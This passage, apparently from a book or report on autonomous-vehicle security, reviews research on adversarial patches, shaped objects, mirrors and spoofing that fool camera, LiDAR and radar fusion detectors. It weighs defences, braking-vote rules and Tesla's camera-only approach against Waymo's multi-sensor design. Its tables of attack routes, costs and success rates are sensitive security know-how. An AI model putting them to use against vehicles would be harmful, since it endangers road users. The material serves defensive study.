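When a LiDAR point lies on the back of a parked car, *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead, many fusion networks compute where that point appears in the camera image. Its horizontal distance from the image centre is *fX/Z*, as explained earlier, and its vertical position is computed the same way. The networks then read the image feature at that position and attach it to the point. If an adversarial pattern covers that part of the car, the point has correct coordinates but a corrupted image feature.

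Later layers calculate with both. In the simplified network that Cheng and colleagues analyse, each fused feature *c<sub>i</sub>* is a weighted sum of image features and LiDAR features. If the pattern changes one image feature by Δ, the fused feature becomes

$$c_i' = c_i + w_i\,\Delta$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight that the network gives to that image feature. The LiDAR terms are the same as before, but the network passes on only the sum, so later layers cannot tell how much of it came from the LiDAR.

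Giving the LiDAR more weight than the camera gives only limited protection against an attack on the image. Suppose a detector adds the image feature to three times the LiDAR feature, subtracts 2, and converts the result to a confidence with the logistic function. When both features equal 1, the result is 2 and the confidence is 88%. A photograph of something irrelevant might give an image feature of 0, which lowers the confidence to 73%. An attacker who optimises the image can push the image feature far outside its ordinary range. At −4, the confidence falls to 5%, although the LiDAR feature is still 1.

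Networks can also attach an image feature to the wrong point. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, give two reasons. A network computes each image feature from a region of the image, so a pattern affects features beyond its edges. A camera also takes its picture in an instant, but the car moves during a rotating LiDAR's full scan, which typically takes about a tenth of a second.

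At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.7 metres in a twentieth of a second. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, this shifts a point 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side by about 15 pixels in the image, unless the software corrects for it. Objects many metres apart in depth can be only a few pixels apart in the image, so features from a nearby pattern can end up on LiDAR points far behind it.

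### The first attacks on fused detectors

Park and colleagues attacked AVOD, an open-source detector that combines camera images with LiDAR point clouds. They had full access to the network, changed pixels directly in recorded KITTI images and left the LiDAR data untouched. Their removal attack hid 94.17% of the 10,920 vehicles the detector had previously found. Their injection attack, which added false vehicles, succeeded 89.1% of the time, even though they had first discarded every candidate box that contained no LiDAR points. The false vehicles were presumably in places where the LiDAR had recorded something else, such as the road or a wall.

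Nobody could print these pixel changes, so the team also computed a single patch to go on any vehicle. It hid the vehicle in 64.03% of cases, while patches of random noise never did. The team added this patch digitally too, and they report its success rate on KITTI's validation images without saying whether they computed the patch on those same images.

A test of how much the AVOD detector depends on each sensor paired the image from one scene with the LiDAR scan from another, for 360,000 combinations of 600 scenes. AVOD still placed 91% of the boxes where the LiDAR data indicated, so it depends mostly on LiDAR. Yet an image computed to disrupt the detector hides almost every car. Its ordinary reliance on the camera is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do through the camera.

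In 2020, Tu and colleagues fooled a LiDAR detector with the shape of an object placed on a vehicle's roof. In a later study, they optimised the object's colours as well as its shape and inserted simulated versions into recorded images and LiDAR scans. They required a single object to work on every vehicle in a dataset. The target detector, MMF, combines image and LiDAR features. The table gives the share of attempts in which the detector missed a vehicle it had previously found or reported one that did not exist. XENITH is a larger dataset recorded in North American cities.

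| Detector | What the object was optimised against | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR data | 33.23% | 32.60% |
| Camera and LiDAR | nothing (random shape and colours) | 7.64% | 9.17% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR data | 10.11% | 15.33% |
| Camera and LiDAR | camera image | 28.43% | 49.59% |
| Camera and LiDAR | both | 34.68% | 49.76% |

On XENITH, adding a camera halved the success rate of an object optimised against the LiDAR data. It also let the attacker target the image, which worked half the time. Optimising against both the image and the LiDAR data worked barely more often. Many of the false detections appeared far behind the object, where its image features had been mapped onto distant LiDAR points.

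The objects were conspicuous, up to 1.6 metres across, and the simulation left out shadows and reflections. Objects computed on one dataset succeeded 17% to 18% of the time on the other, roughly twice as often as random objects.

### Patches against six camera-LiDAR models

Cheng and colleagues studied the same question with stronger detectors. They tested six camera-LiDAR models that ranked near the top of the nuScenes leaderboard and one camera-only model, BEVFormer. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of each model.

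They first located the parts of the image where changes do the most harm. Their method optimises a disturbance over the whole image together with a mask that sets the disturbance's strength at each place. It penalises strength anywhere in the mask, so the mask stays strong only where the disturbance does enough harm to outweigh the penalty. For four of the fusion models, those places were mostly the vehicles and pedestrians. For the other two, they covered the whole scene, including empty road. These two are unrelated models that are both called BEVFusion, one from MIT and one from Peking University (PKU).

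This suggested placing a patch either on the back of a vehicle ahead, where it covered one square metre, or on the road 7 metres in front of a stationary car, where it measured 2 by 2.5 metres. For the vehicle patch, the table shows each model's average confidence in detecting the target, and anything below 0.3 counts as a miss. For the road patch, it shows mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision averaged over all object types, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

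| Model | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, patch on vehicle | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
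| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

The vehicle patch worked on all six fusion models and reduced the average confidence from 0.728 to 0.156, while detection of other objects hardly changed. The paper's abstract highlights a fall in mAP from 0.824 to 0.353, but that result is for the road patch on one model. The road patch had practically no effect on four of the six models.

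The damage from a camera attack bears little relation to how much the camera improves accuracy. On the nuScenes benchmark, adding the camera to LiDAR raises DeepInteraction's score only from 0.692 to 0.699. But the patch cut the model's confidence in the target vehicle by 83%, compared with 90% for the camera-only model.

The team computed each patch on the first half of a recording and tested it on the second half, with the same target vehicle or the same junction, which is easier than a test on a real road. The road patch also worked only at close range. A larger version, 3 by 5 metres, cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% to 71% at distances of 7 to 9 metres, by 9% at 9.5 metres and by almost nothing at 10 metres. The patch endangers people around a car that has stopped at a junction. A car arriving at 50 km/h should already have detected them before the last 10 metres, which it covers in about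 0.7 seconds.

The vehicle patch's effect also depended on distance. In a simulator, the one-metre-square patch reduced DeepInteraction's confidence by 78% at 15 metres, while a half-metre-square patch reduced it by only 4%.

For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues printed the road patch and photographed three people standing near it, using a phone on a tripod. They replaced the front camera's images in 30 recorded nuScenes frames with these photographs and kept the original LiDAR data, which came from a different place with pedestrians in similar positions. Average detection confidence for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. Without the patch, the new photographs scored almost the same as the original images, which suggests that the substitution itself did not cause the drop. The test shows that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but it involved no vehicle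 and no LiDAR at the scene.

### Cameras combined with radar

Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to radar. They tested five published camera-radar models on nuScenes data, corrupting one sensor's data at a time. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and a radar version of DORN estimate distance across the whole image. The eight camera attacks were three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur (which an attacker can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser with sound) and distortion from an extra lens placed in front of the camera. The three radar attacks changed the distances of radar points, removed points or added false ones.

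The table compares the strongest version of one camera attack with the strongest version of each radar attack. It gives the change in mAP for the two detectors and the change in average error for the three depth models. A lower mAP or a higher error means worse performance.

| Model | Vertical motion blur | Radar distances off by 200% | 70% of radar points removed | 50% more radar points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
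| RADIANT (mAP) | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN (mAP) | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA (error) | +175% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | +412% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN (error) | +333% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

These are relative changes because the clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests. CRN's clean score, for example, is 0.473 in one and 0.575 in the other, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain why. RC-PDA appears twice in the camera results, so the table uses the version whose clean error is closer to RC-PDA's clean error in the radar tests.

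The camera attacks probably harmed the detectors more than the 25% suggests, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images and nuScenes cars have six cameras. The eight attacks differed, but the strongest version of each lowered RADIANT's mAP from 0.363 to between 0.270 and 0.285. The five unaltered cameras seem to have kept the score from falling further, in which case the model was detecting almost nothing in the front view.

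Zhou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how the models use radar. Radar points are sparse, so the models rely on the camera for most of the scene, which is largely why corrupted radar affects them little. The detectors generally propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal and give little weight to doubtful ones. A false radar point in empty space matches no proposal, so the model drops it. For the same reason, a correct radar point cannot recover an object that the camera missed.

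None of the camera attacks was a printed pattern. A patch covers a small area and is optimised against the network, whereas blur covers the whole image and is not, so the figures don't carry over to patches. The radar attacks edited recorded point clouds and used no transmitter or reflector, and there is no common scale for comparing the loss of 70% of the points with a given amount of blur. A skilled attacker would also place a phantom where the camera might plausibly propose an object. Zhou and colleagues did not test attacks on both sensors at once.

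### Objects that fool several sensors at once

Late fusion should resist a printed pattern better, since the LiDAR detector still reports the object. Some of the researchers who carried out the 2019 laser attack on Apollo later looked for a single object that both detectors would miss. Paint hardly affects LiDAR, so they changed the object's shape. Small dents move the LiDAR points and alter the shading and outline in the camera image. The result is a traffic cone or similar object that looks slightly battered.

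Cao and colleagues tested the idea on the late-fusion software in Apollo and Autoware, using three types of object, each in 100 recorded KITTI scenes. In at least 91% of the attacks, both the camera network and the LiDAR network missed the object. Random dents of similar size had this effect in only 8% of cases, so the objects disappeared because of the optimisation rather than the damage itself. An object computed for one combination of networks worked on others about 75% of the time.

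The physical evidence comes in two parts because the team lost access to its test vehicle midway. Before that, the team drove the vehicle around a 75-centimetre 3D-printed cube with a real LiDAR. Apollo's LiDAR network detected the cube in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. This test did not use the camera.

They later tested both sensors on a miniature road, with a cone printed at a scale of 1 to 6.67. The cone went undetected by both networks at 18 of 20 positions, compared with one for an ordinary cone. A LiDAR network for which they had not optimised the cone missed it at 17 of 20 positions, but also missed the ordinary cone at four. With 20 positions, a measured rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. At full scale, the positions would be only 3 to 3.5 metres ahead, too close for a car at 30 km/h to stop. For longer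 distances, where detection could still prevent a crash, the evidence comes from digitally inserting the cone into recordings. At 5 to 35 metres, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

In a simulator, Apollo drove into the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. Like most attacks in this field, the attack requires full knowledge of the software. In *Poster*, a short follow-up, Cao, Wang and colleagues report that they had informed 31 companies by January 2022, of which 18 had replied and begun to investigate.

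Cao and colleagues suggest that adding radar might make the attack harder, though they warn that an object's shape affects radar too. Plastic and foam objects also return only weak radar echoes. In 2024 Yi Zhu and colleagues reported hiding a vehicle from a test car that fused camera, LiDAR and radar, using two small objects that combined metal foil with coloured stickers. The foil can redirect both laser light and radar waves, while the stickers disturb the camera. However, the attack needs foil of the right shape, so it loses the main advantage of a printed pattern, which is that anyone with the file and a printer can make it.

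The experiments in this section tested particular networks, most of them published by researchers, against an attacker who knew the network in detail. None of the experiments used a car on sale to the public.

### Training fused models against attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked examples with correct labels to the training data so that the network learns to detect the object despite the attack. Computing a new rooftop object from scratch at every step would have taken too much computation, so Tu and colleagues kept one object and updated it continually as the network learned. They also used feature denoising, which adds blocks to the image network that average each feature with similar features elsewhere in the image. This averaging reduces the influence of isolated, extreme values like those an attacker produces.

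The table compares the defences that the three teams measured. Performance losses are those measured without an attack, and average precision (AP) is given in points out of 100.

| Study | Defence | Attack success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | none | 49.76% | |
| | JPEG compression of images | 49.60% | 0.12 points of AP |
| | adversarial training | 14.97% | about 0.5 points |
| | adversarial training and feature denoising | 10.82% | 0.67 points |
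| Park and colleagues | none | 94% removal, 89% injection | |
| | training on distorted images, such as fog and snow | 92%, 85% | not given |
| | loss function and fusion layer for one bad sensor | 80%, 39% | lower AP, no figure |
| | adversarial training | 63%, 51% | lower AP, no figure |
| Cao and colleagues | median smoothing of inputs | 66%, from 100% | ordinary cone still detected |
| | altered objects in training data | 69% | ordinary object still detected |

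Adversarial training with denoising gave the best result of these. With it, the optimised object succeeded 10.82% of the time, little more than the 9.17% for a random object against the undefended detector. Missed vehicles fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, but false detections fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%. Tu and colleagues think the remaining false detections come partly from image features that are matched to the wrong LiDAR points. Training the network to ignore strange textures doesn't correct that error, so the fusion step would need better geometry and timing.

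The team trained and tested the detector against the same kind of object in the same place on the roof, and they warn that it may not generalise to attacks it was not trained on. Cao and colleagues had less success with a form of adversarial training that needs little computation, as 95% of attacks still worked after 900 passes through the training data. They also note that an attacker who knows about median smoothing, which replaces each value with the middle one among its neighbours, can optimise the attack to get past it.

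### Adjusting the weight of each sensor

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each sensor is at a given moment and weight it accordingly. The textbook way to combine two distance estimates shows both the attraction and the difficulty. If the camera estimates a distance *d<sub>c</sub>* with uncertainty *σ<sub>c</sub>*, and the radar estimates *d<sub>r</sub>* with uncertainty *σ<sub>r</sub>*, the best combination of independent estimates is

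$$d = \frac{d_c/\sigma_c^2 + d_r/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_r^2}$$

Suppose an adversarial pattern makes the camera's depth network estimate a car's distance as 60 metres when it is 20. If the camera's uncertainty is 3 metres and the radar's is half a metre, inverse-variance weighting gives a combined estimate of 21 metres, so the attack has almost no effect. But if the pattern also lowers the network's estimated uncertainty to half a metre, the combined estimate is 40 metres. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacked sensor can remain highly confident while its output is wrong.

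Zhou and colleagues therefore propose that a fusion system should combine each sensor's own uncertainty with a measure of how well the sensors agree, and switch to a path that depends mainly on radar when the camera fails badly. The system can't tell from disagreement alone which sensor is wrong, so they suggest also comparing the readings with what it expected from previous frames. They did not build or test this design, so it is unknown how much it would help, how much accuracy it would lose in ordinary driving, or how much delay it would add. The radar path would also have to work with sparse points that current models treat as a supplement.

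The nearest measured equivalent is Taewan Kim and Joydeep Ghosh's method of training a fused network to withstand noise in any one input. In Park and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of injection attacks from 89% to 39%, but that of removal attacks only from 94% to 80%, because Kim and Ghosh designed it to resist random noise, not an optimised image.

### Relying less on the camera

A developer can also limit how far a pattern's influence spreads by choosing a different image network. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the two models vulnerable to the road patch use a transformer for images, a type of network in which distant parts of an image can affect one another. Most of the others use convolutional networks, whose features depend mainly on nearby pixels. When the team retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional image network, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects.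 They recommend this choice, but show the change only as a sensitivity map and do not report the retrained model's accuracy. A convolutional network would not stop a patch on the object, which worked on every model.

Removing the camera from 3D detection makes printed patterns irrelevant to that task but lowers accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' paper, benchmark mAP without camera data falls from 0.664 to 0.576 for BEVFusion-MIT, from 0.679 to 0.649 for BEVFusion-PKU, and from 0.699 to 0.692 for DeepInteraction. For some models, the camera adds so little accuracy that leaving it out of the detector seems worthwhile.

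However, removing the camera to stop printed patterns makes the detector easier to fool with a shaped object. The rooftop object optimised against LiDAR data succeeded 32.6% of the time on a LiDAR-only detector and 15.3% on the fused one. Running a second, LiDAR-only detector beside the fused one would keep the camera's benefit and still give the car a result that no printed pattern can change. This would need more computation and a rule for cases where the two detectors disagree.

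## Choosing sensors to withstand adversarial attack

If a car runs a LiDAR-only detector alongside a fused one, the two may disagree about the same stretch of road, so the designer has to decide in advance which one controls the brakes. The right choice depends on which attacks the car is likely to face, how each attack affects each sensor, and what an attacker needs to carry it out.

### Attack routes and what they need

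| Route | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print | Missed, false or mislabelled objects | Same distance, perhaps different intensity | No effect unless the ink conducts |
| Mirror | Reflected scene in place of the real one | Phantoms, hidden objects | Can send the wave elsewhere |
| Absorber | Looks like a dark surface | Missing points, mostly far away or on weak sensors | Shorter detection range, if the material absorbs radar waves |
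| Metamaterial tag | Looks like an ordinary sheet | Ordinary surface | False distance, angle or speed, missing objects |
| Laser | Dazzle, misread traffic lights | Phantoms, hidden objects, jamming | No effect |
| Radio signal | No effect at radar frequencies | No effect at radar frequencies, though other interference can disturb the electronics | Phantoms, hidden objects, jamming |
| Shaped object | Changed outline and shading | Missed or false detections | Weaker or redirected echo |

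Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, sorted published attacks on cars, drones and other robotic vehicles into those costing under $100, $100 to $1,000, and over $1,000. The next table uses these price bands for print, lasers, radio signals and shaped objects. The mirror figure is the amount Yahia and colleagues spent on their mirrors, and the skill column is a judgement based on the experiments described so far.

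| Route | Money | Skill | Knowledge | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print | Under $100 | Moderate to compute a pattern, almost none to print one | The vision model or a close substitute | Only to put it up |
| Mirror | About $60 | Low | The car's approach path | Only to set it up |
| Absorber | Probably under $100 | Low | The LiDAR model, and for position attacks the matching software | Only to put it up |
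| Metamaterial tag | Low, from commercial materials | High to design, low to place | The radar's frequency band and viewing angle | Only to put it up |
| Laser | Over $1,000 | High | The scan pattern for phantoms, less for jamming | Equipment in line of sight throughout |
| Radio signal | Over $1,000 | High | The waveform, unless the device returns the radar's own signal | Equipment in line of sight throughout |
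| Shaped object | $100 to $1,000 | High to compute, moderate to make | Usually the full detector | Only to place it |

Xu and colleagues put equipment for spoofing a 76 GHz car radar at more than $10,000, but they also mention a team that had already found a cheaper way. That price is four years old and has probably fallen. They also note a trade-off, since people can notice a sticker or an odd object but not an infrared beam or a radio signal.

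Printing is the only one of these routes that works from a file anyone can download, and it affects only the camera. A mirror is nearly as cheap and requires no knowledge of the car's software, so a poor or unskilled attacker could still fool a car that has LiDAR. A mirror's metal coating should also reflect radar waves, so in principle a mirror in front of an obstacle could hide it from all three sensors, although the sensors might detect the mirror's frame and edges. Nobody seems to have tested this.

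A sensor error must also pass through fusion, tracking and planning before it makes the vehicle do something dangerous. Another paper with the short title *SoK*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), reviewed 121 papers and traced this path for each sensor error. In its analysis, a patch that hides an object from the camera leads to a collision only if the vehicle detects objects by camera alone. LiDAR spoofing has to dominate the fusion, and radar spoofing needs a vehicle that relies on radar alone. These conditions come from expert judgement, and the one for cameras is too reassuring. Cheng and colleagues' patch worked on networks that had correct LiDAR data, because the fusion itself spread the error.

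### How the braking rule changes the odds

Suppose a car runs a separate detector for each of its three sensors, and an attacker tries to hide a pedestrian from all three at once. The attacker's chance of success is 0.9 against the camera, 0.3 against the LiDAR and 0.2 against the radar, and the three outcomes are independent. All numbers in this example are made up.

If the car brakes when any sensor detects the pedestrian, it fails only when the attacker defeats all three:

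$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.054$$

If it brakes when at least two of the three agree, it fails when the attacker defeats any two, or all three:

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.054 = 0.402$$

If it brakes only when all three agree, defeating one is enough:

$$1 - 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.944$$

The ranking of the rules reverses for an injection attack. If the attacker puts a phantom object into each sensor's output with the same probabilities as before, the any-sensor rule brakes unnecessarily 94.4% of the time, two-of-three voting 40.2%, and the all-three rule 5.4%.

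| The car brakes when | Misses a real pedestrian | Brakes for a phantom | Misses a real pedestrian, fully overlapping attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sensor detects something | 5.4% | 94.4% | 20% |
| LiDAR or radar detects something | 6% | 44% | 20% |
| two of three sensors agree | 40.2% | 40.2% | 30% |
| all three sensors agree | 94.4% | 5.4% | 90% |

The rule in the second row ignores the camera for this one decision. Compared with the any-sensor rule, it misses the pedestrian only slightly more often and brakes for phantoms less than half as often. Two-of-three voting does badly because it gives the easily fooled camera the same weight as the LiDAR, so an attacker who has fooled the camera needs to fool only one more sensor.

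In the last column, the sensors' failures are no longer assumed to be independent. One object might defeat several sensors, as the foil and stickers in Yi Zhu's experiment did. In the extreme case, every attempt that beats the radar also beats the LiDAR and the camera. All three then fail together 20% of the time, nearly four times as often as if their failures were independent. The figure cannot rise further, because the attacker beats the radar only 20% of the time. The two stricter rules do slightly better with this overlap, because the failures are spread over fewer attempts.

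The any-sensor rule prevents about 35 more misses than two-of-three voting in every 100 removal attacks, but causes about 54 more needless stops in every 100 injection attacks. If the two kinds of attack are equally common, the any-sensor rule is better if a missed pedestrian is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a needless stop, as it nearly always is.

Ordinary false alarms make the any-sensor rule hard to use. Suppose each of the three sensors reports a false obstacle once every 33 hours, the rate in the earlier example of a radar that misplaces bridges and signs. The any-sensor rule would then brake unnecessarily every 11 hours. Two-of-three voting would do so about once in 150 years, if the false alarms were independent and had to fall within the same second. Real false alarms are less independent, since a cloud of spray can affect camera and LiDAR together, but the gap is so large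 that designers have good reason to want a second sensor to confirm an obstacle.

Requiring sensors to confirm each other's detections can leave a system vulnerable to printed patterns, even when its LiDAR and radar are unaffected. Suppose that, without an attack, the camera misses 2% of pedestrians, the LiDAR 5% and the radar 10%, each independently. A system that requires two of the three sensors to detect a pedestrian then misses 0.8%. If a printed pattern raises the camera's miss rate to 90%, the system misses 13%, because the camera can no longer reliably compensate when the LiDAR or radar misses a pedestrian.

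### Consistency checks

A consistency check compares what two sensors report about the same place. The simplest version looks for a counterpart, for example whether any LiDAR points lie inside the box that the camera detector has drawn around a car. A finer version compares measurements. With *d* for the camera's and the radar's distance estimates and *σ* for their uncertainties, as before, the software computes

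$$z = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2}}$$

and raises an alarm when *z* exceeds a threshold, often about 3. With uncertainties of 3 metres and half a metre, a pattern that changes the camera's estimate from 20 to 60 metres gives a *z* of 13. A pattern that changes it from 20 to 28 metres gives 2.6 and raises no alarm.

An attacker who knows the threshold can therefore stay below it. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes checking one sensor against another as one of the best ways to prevent attacks on sensing, but adds that someone who knows how the measurements relate can often build false data that pass the check. One remedy it names is moving target defence, in which the system keeps changing something the attacker would have to know. Randomised radar sweeps use the same idea.

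Two sensors can also agree on an object that isn't there. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attacker who uses infrared light to create a false object in the camera image and a spoofing device to create a matching cluster of LiDAR points. The attack deceived a fusion model in 85.5% of cases across 400 KITTI scenes. Khan inserted image patches and synthetic points, already aligned in three dimensions, into recordings and used no attack hardware. Alignment is the hard part outdoors. Sato and colleagues could place an accurate pattern of points on only one of the nine LiDARs they examined. Khan's result shows that a fusion model can accept well-matched false data from both sensors, but it is weak evidence of how often an attacker could produce such data.

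Checks also go wrong when software treats missing data as evidence of empty space. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, consider LiDAR point clouds harder to attack than images, but point out that a LiDAR system treats a pulse that never returns as a sign that nothing is there. The pulse may have met an absorbing cloth, clear glass or a tilted mirror. A return from a wall 60 metres away is much better evidence that the path to the wall is clear, though a mirror can fake that as well. A careful design marks each part of the road as occupied, free or unknown, and counts a part as free only when a return from beyond it supports that.

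All these checks assume that the sensor accurately reports what reaches it. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) considers malicious software inside the LiDAR, which an attacker can activate from a distance with a modulated signal. A pulse fingerprint does not protect against this because the software falsifies the data after the light has passed the check. The paper's first priority is to protect the sensor with signed firmware, keys anchored in hardware and a start-up process that runs only approved code. Its second is a way for the car to verify which code the sensor is running. It ranks checks between sensors last, since a compromised LiDAR can keep producing plausible output.

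### When two sensors disagree

If the LiDAR reports an obstacle and the camera does not, either the camera missed a real obstacle or the LiDAR reported a phantom on an empty road. The readings are identical in both cases, so the disagreement shows that one sensor is wrong but not which one.

Which sensor to trust depends heavily on things the car cannot observe, as another set of made-up numbers shows. If one place in 100 holds an obstacle, the camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the LiDAR reports a phantom in one empty place in 10,000, then an obstacle that only the LiDAR reports is real about 9% of the time. If an attacker puts a pattern on the obstacle that makes the camera miss it nine times in ten, that figure rises to about 99%. A rule tuned on ordinary driving would therefore wrongly trust the camera during an attack.

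A third sensor can settle whether an obstacle is real if the attack has not affected that sensor. If the radar detects 80% of real obstacles and reports a phantom in a given place once in 1,000, a radar detection raises the probability that the obstacle is real from 9% to 99%. A missing detection lowers it to 2%, which is too low if the obstacle is made of foam that returns almost no echo. Each sensor's own signal can also show signs of an attack, such as the scattered points of a jammed LiDAR, a rise in a radar's noise, or an object that appears suddenly between frames.

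A car can slow gently when one sensor detects an obstacle and brake hard once a second sensor confirms it. At 50 km/h, a car that slows at 2 metres per second squared for 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 needs about 27 metres to stop, compared with 14 if it brakes hard immediately. At 120 km/h, the same procedure needs about 114 metres instead of 80. In town, a LiDAR or radar will usually have detected the obstacle early enough to allow for this delay. On a motorway it may not have, which is one reason to set lower speed limits for any system that needs confirmation.

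If the sensors keep disagreeing, the car should treat the place as occupied and either drive round it, if another lane is clearly free, or stop. A driver-assistance system can hand over to the driver, but it must leave the driver enough time to react. The 17 frames in Mark Rober's painted-wall test were too few. An attacker can exploit this caution to force a needless stop, for example by jamming the LiDAR, but that is still better than driving into someone.

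A phantom outside the car's path can still make the car brake. Zhang and colleagues think a convincing false object within 5 metres is difficult to produce on modern LiDARs. They consider a moving phantom at medium range more feasible, because the prediction software can extend its path into the car's lane, making the car brake for the predicted collision. A cross-check therefore has to cover objects at the edge of the scene as well as those in the car's path.

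### Tasks that only a camera does well

Some information exists only as colour or print. A traffic light shows its state by colour and position, and neither LiDAR nor radar measures a lamp's colour. As explained earlier, neither can read the number on a sign. Lane markings are a partial exception, because reflective paint stands out in LiDAR intensity on a dry road. Worn, wet or temporary markings still mostly need a camera, and radar's resolution is too coarse for them.

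For these tasks, a car with five LiDARs is about as vulnerable to a printed pattern as a car with none. In the voting example, the other sensors cannot vote, but they can still limit the damage. If a pattern makes the car misclassify a red light as green, the LiDAR and radar can detect crossing traffic and the car can brake. If a false marking steers the car towards the verge, they can detect the kerb or barrier.

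Map data, radio messages and a second camera can help a car check what its camera sees. Zhang and colleagues list sign attacks as a danger to vehicles without map data, since a stored speed limit of 30 contradicts a sign that reads 80. A map cannot cover temporary signs at roadworks. It can store the position of every traffic light but not its current colour, so if the camera misses a light, the car can treat its state as unknown and slow down. Some traffic lights broadcast their state by radio, but an attacker can forge these messages unless the car verifies the sender. Using two cameras with different neural networks also helps, because a pattern computed for one model often fails on another.

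### The case for cameras alone

Tesla is the main advocate of driving with cameras alone. According to Fortune (2025), Elon Musk called LiDAR "a fool's errand" in 2019 and described the sensors as expensive and unnecessary. In August 2025, he also argued that LiDAR and radar increase risk because they sometimes disagree with cameras, asking "which one wins?" (quoted in Teslarati). He said Tesla switched off its radars to make the cars safer.

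Cost is a strong argument for using only cameras. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that exact prices are commercially sensitive but that cameras are certainly cheaper than LiDAR. Serving the American market alone would take millions of robotaxis. If camera-only driving works, a Tesla Cybercab will cost a fraction of what a Waymo does, and a cheaper car could reach more people sooner.

Removing the LiDAR ends the disagreement between sensors but leaves the camera's error in place. In the voting example, a camera-only car misses the pedestrian 90% of the time, with no disagreement to reveal the error. Musk's question about disagreement is still fair, as the two-sensor example shows, and his argument is stronger for false alarms, because a badly designed rule can let one poor sensor trigger the brakes.

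If any sensor can trigger braking by itself, a car with fewer sensors gives attackers fewer ways to fake an obstacle. Under the same rule, however, having fewer sensors can make a real obstacle easier to hide, because the attacker must defeat every sensor to hide it. A Tesla is immune to LiDAR spoofing, but according to the table of costs, an attacker now needs a printer instead of $1,000 of equipment and a line of sight.

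Reports suggest that Tesla's cars became less safe after it dropped radar, but the evidence is limited. The company announced the change for new cars in May 2021 and soon began disabling radar in cars already on the road. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which former employees, test drivers, safety officials and others described a rise in crashes and near misses afterwards. Their account rests on interviews, some anonymous, and includes no crash rate. Musk claimed that safety improved, but he gave no figures either. In the repeat of the painted-wall test, a newer Tesla stopped and an older one did not, which suggests that cameras and software have improved since.

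### The case for several kinds of sensor

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, treats a mix of sensors as essential. According to ArenaEV's summary of its reasoning, cameras read speed limit signs and the colour of traffic lights but can be blinded by low winter sun and thick spray, while LiDAR measures three-dimensional shape and radar works through heavy rain and fog. The company's fifth-generation system has five LiDARs, six radars and 29 cameras, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk once said Waymo's robotaxis can't drive on highways*. The Slashdot headline *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* indicates that its chief executive was still arguing against relying on cameras alone in August 2026.

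Musk also claimed in August 2025 that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because of sensor disagreement. Futurism pointed out that the company had been testing there since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel and no paying customers. According to Briefly, Waymo began driving on highways a few months after Musk's claim. Engineers can evidently manage sensor disagreement, at least in ordinary traffic.

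That success does not prove that the extra sensors made the difference. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Fortune that one has to consider how a company builds, tests and validates a system as a whole. He declined to say directly whether camera-only cars were safe for public roads, and said a statistical comparison was impossible because companies do not publish comparable safety measures. The article also mentions Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which suspended operations even though its cars had LiDAR and radar.

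Both companies' statements are about ordinary driving and do not mention adversarial patterns, mirrors or spoofing. A good safety record on public roads is weak evidence about attacks that hardly anyone has tried there. The evidence on security comes from experiments, which favour using several kinds of sensor, provided the software lets a range sensor trigger braking when the camera is wrong. A fused network that lets the camera override correct LiDAR points loses much of the benefit of the extra hardware.

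### What the cybersecurity rules cover

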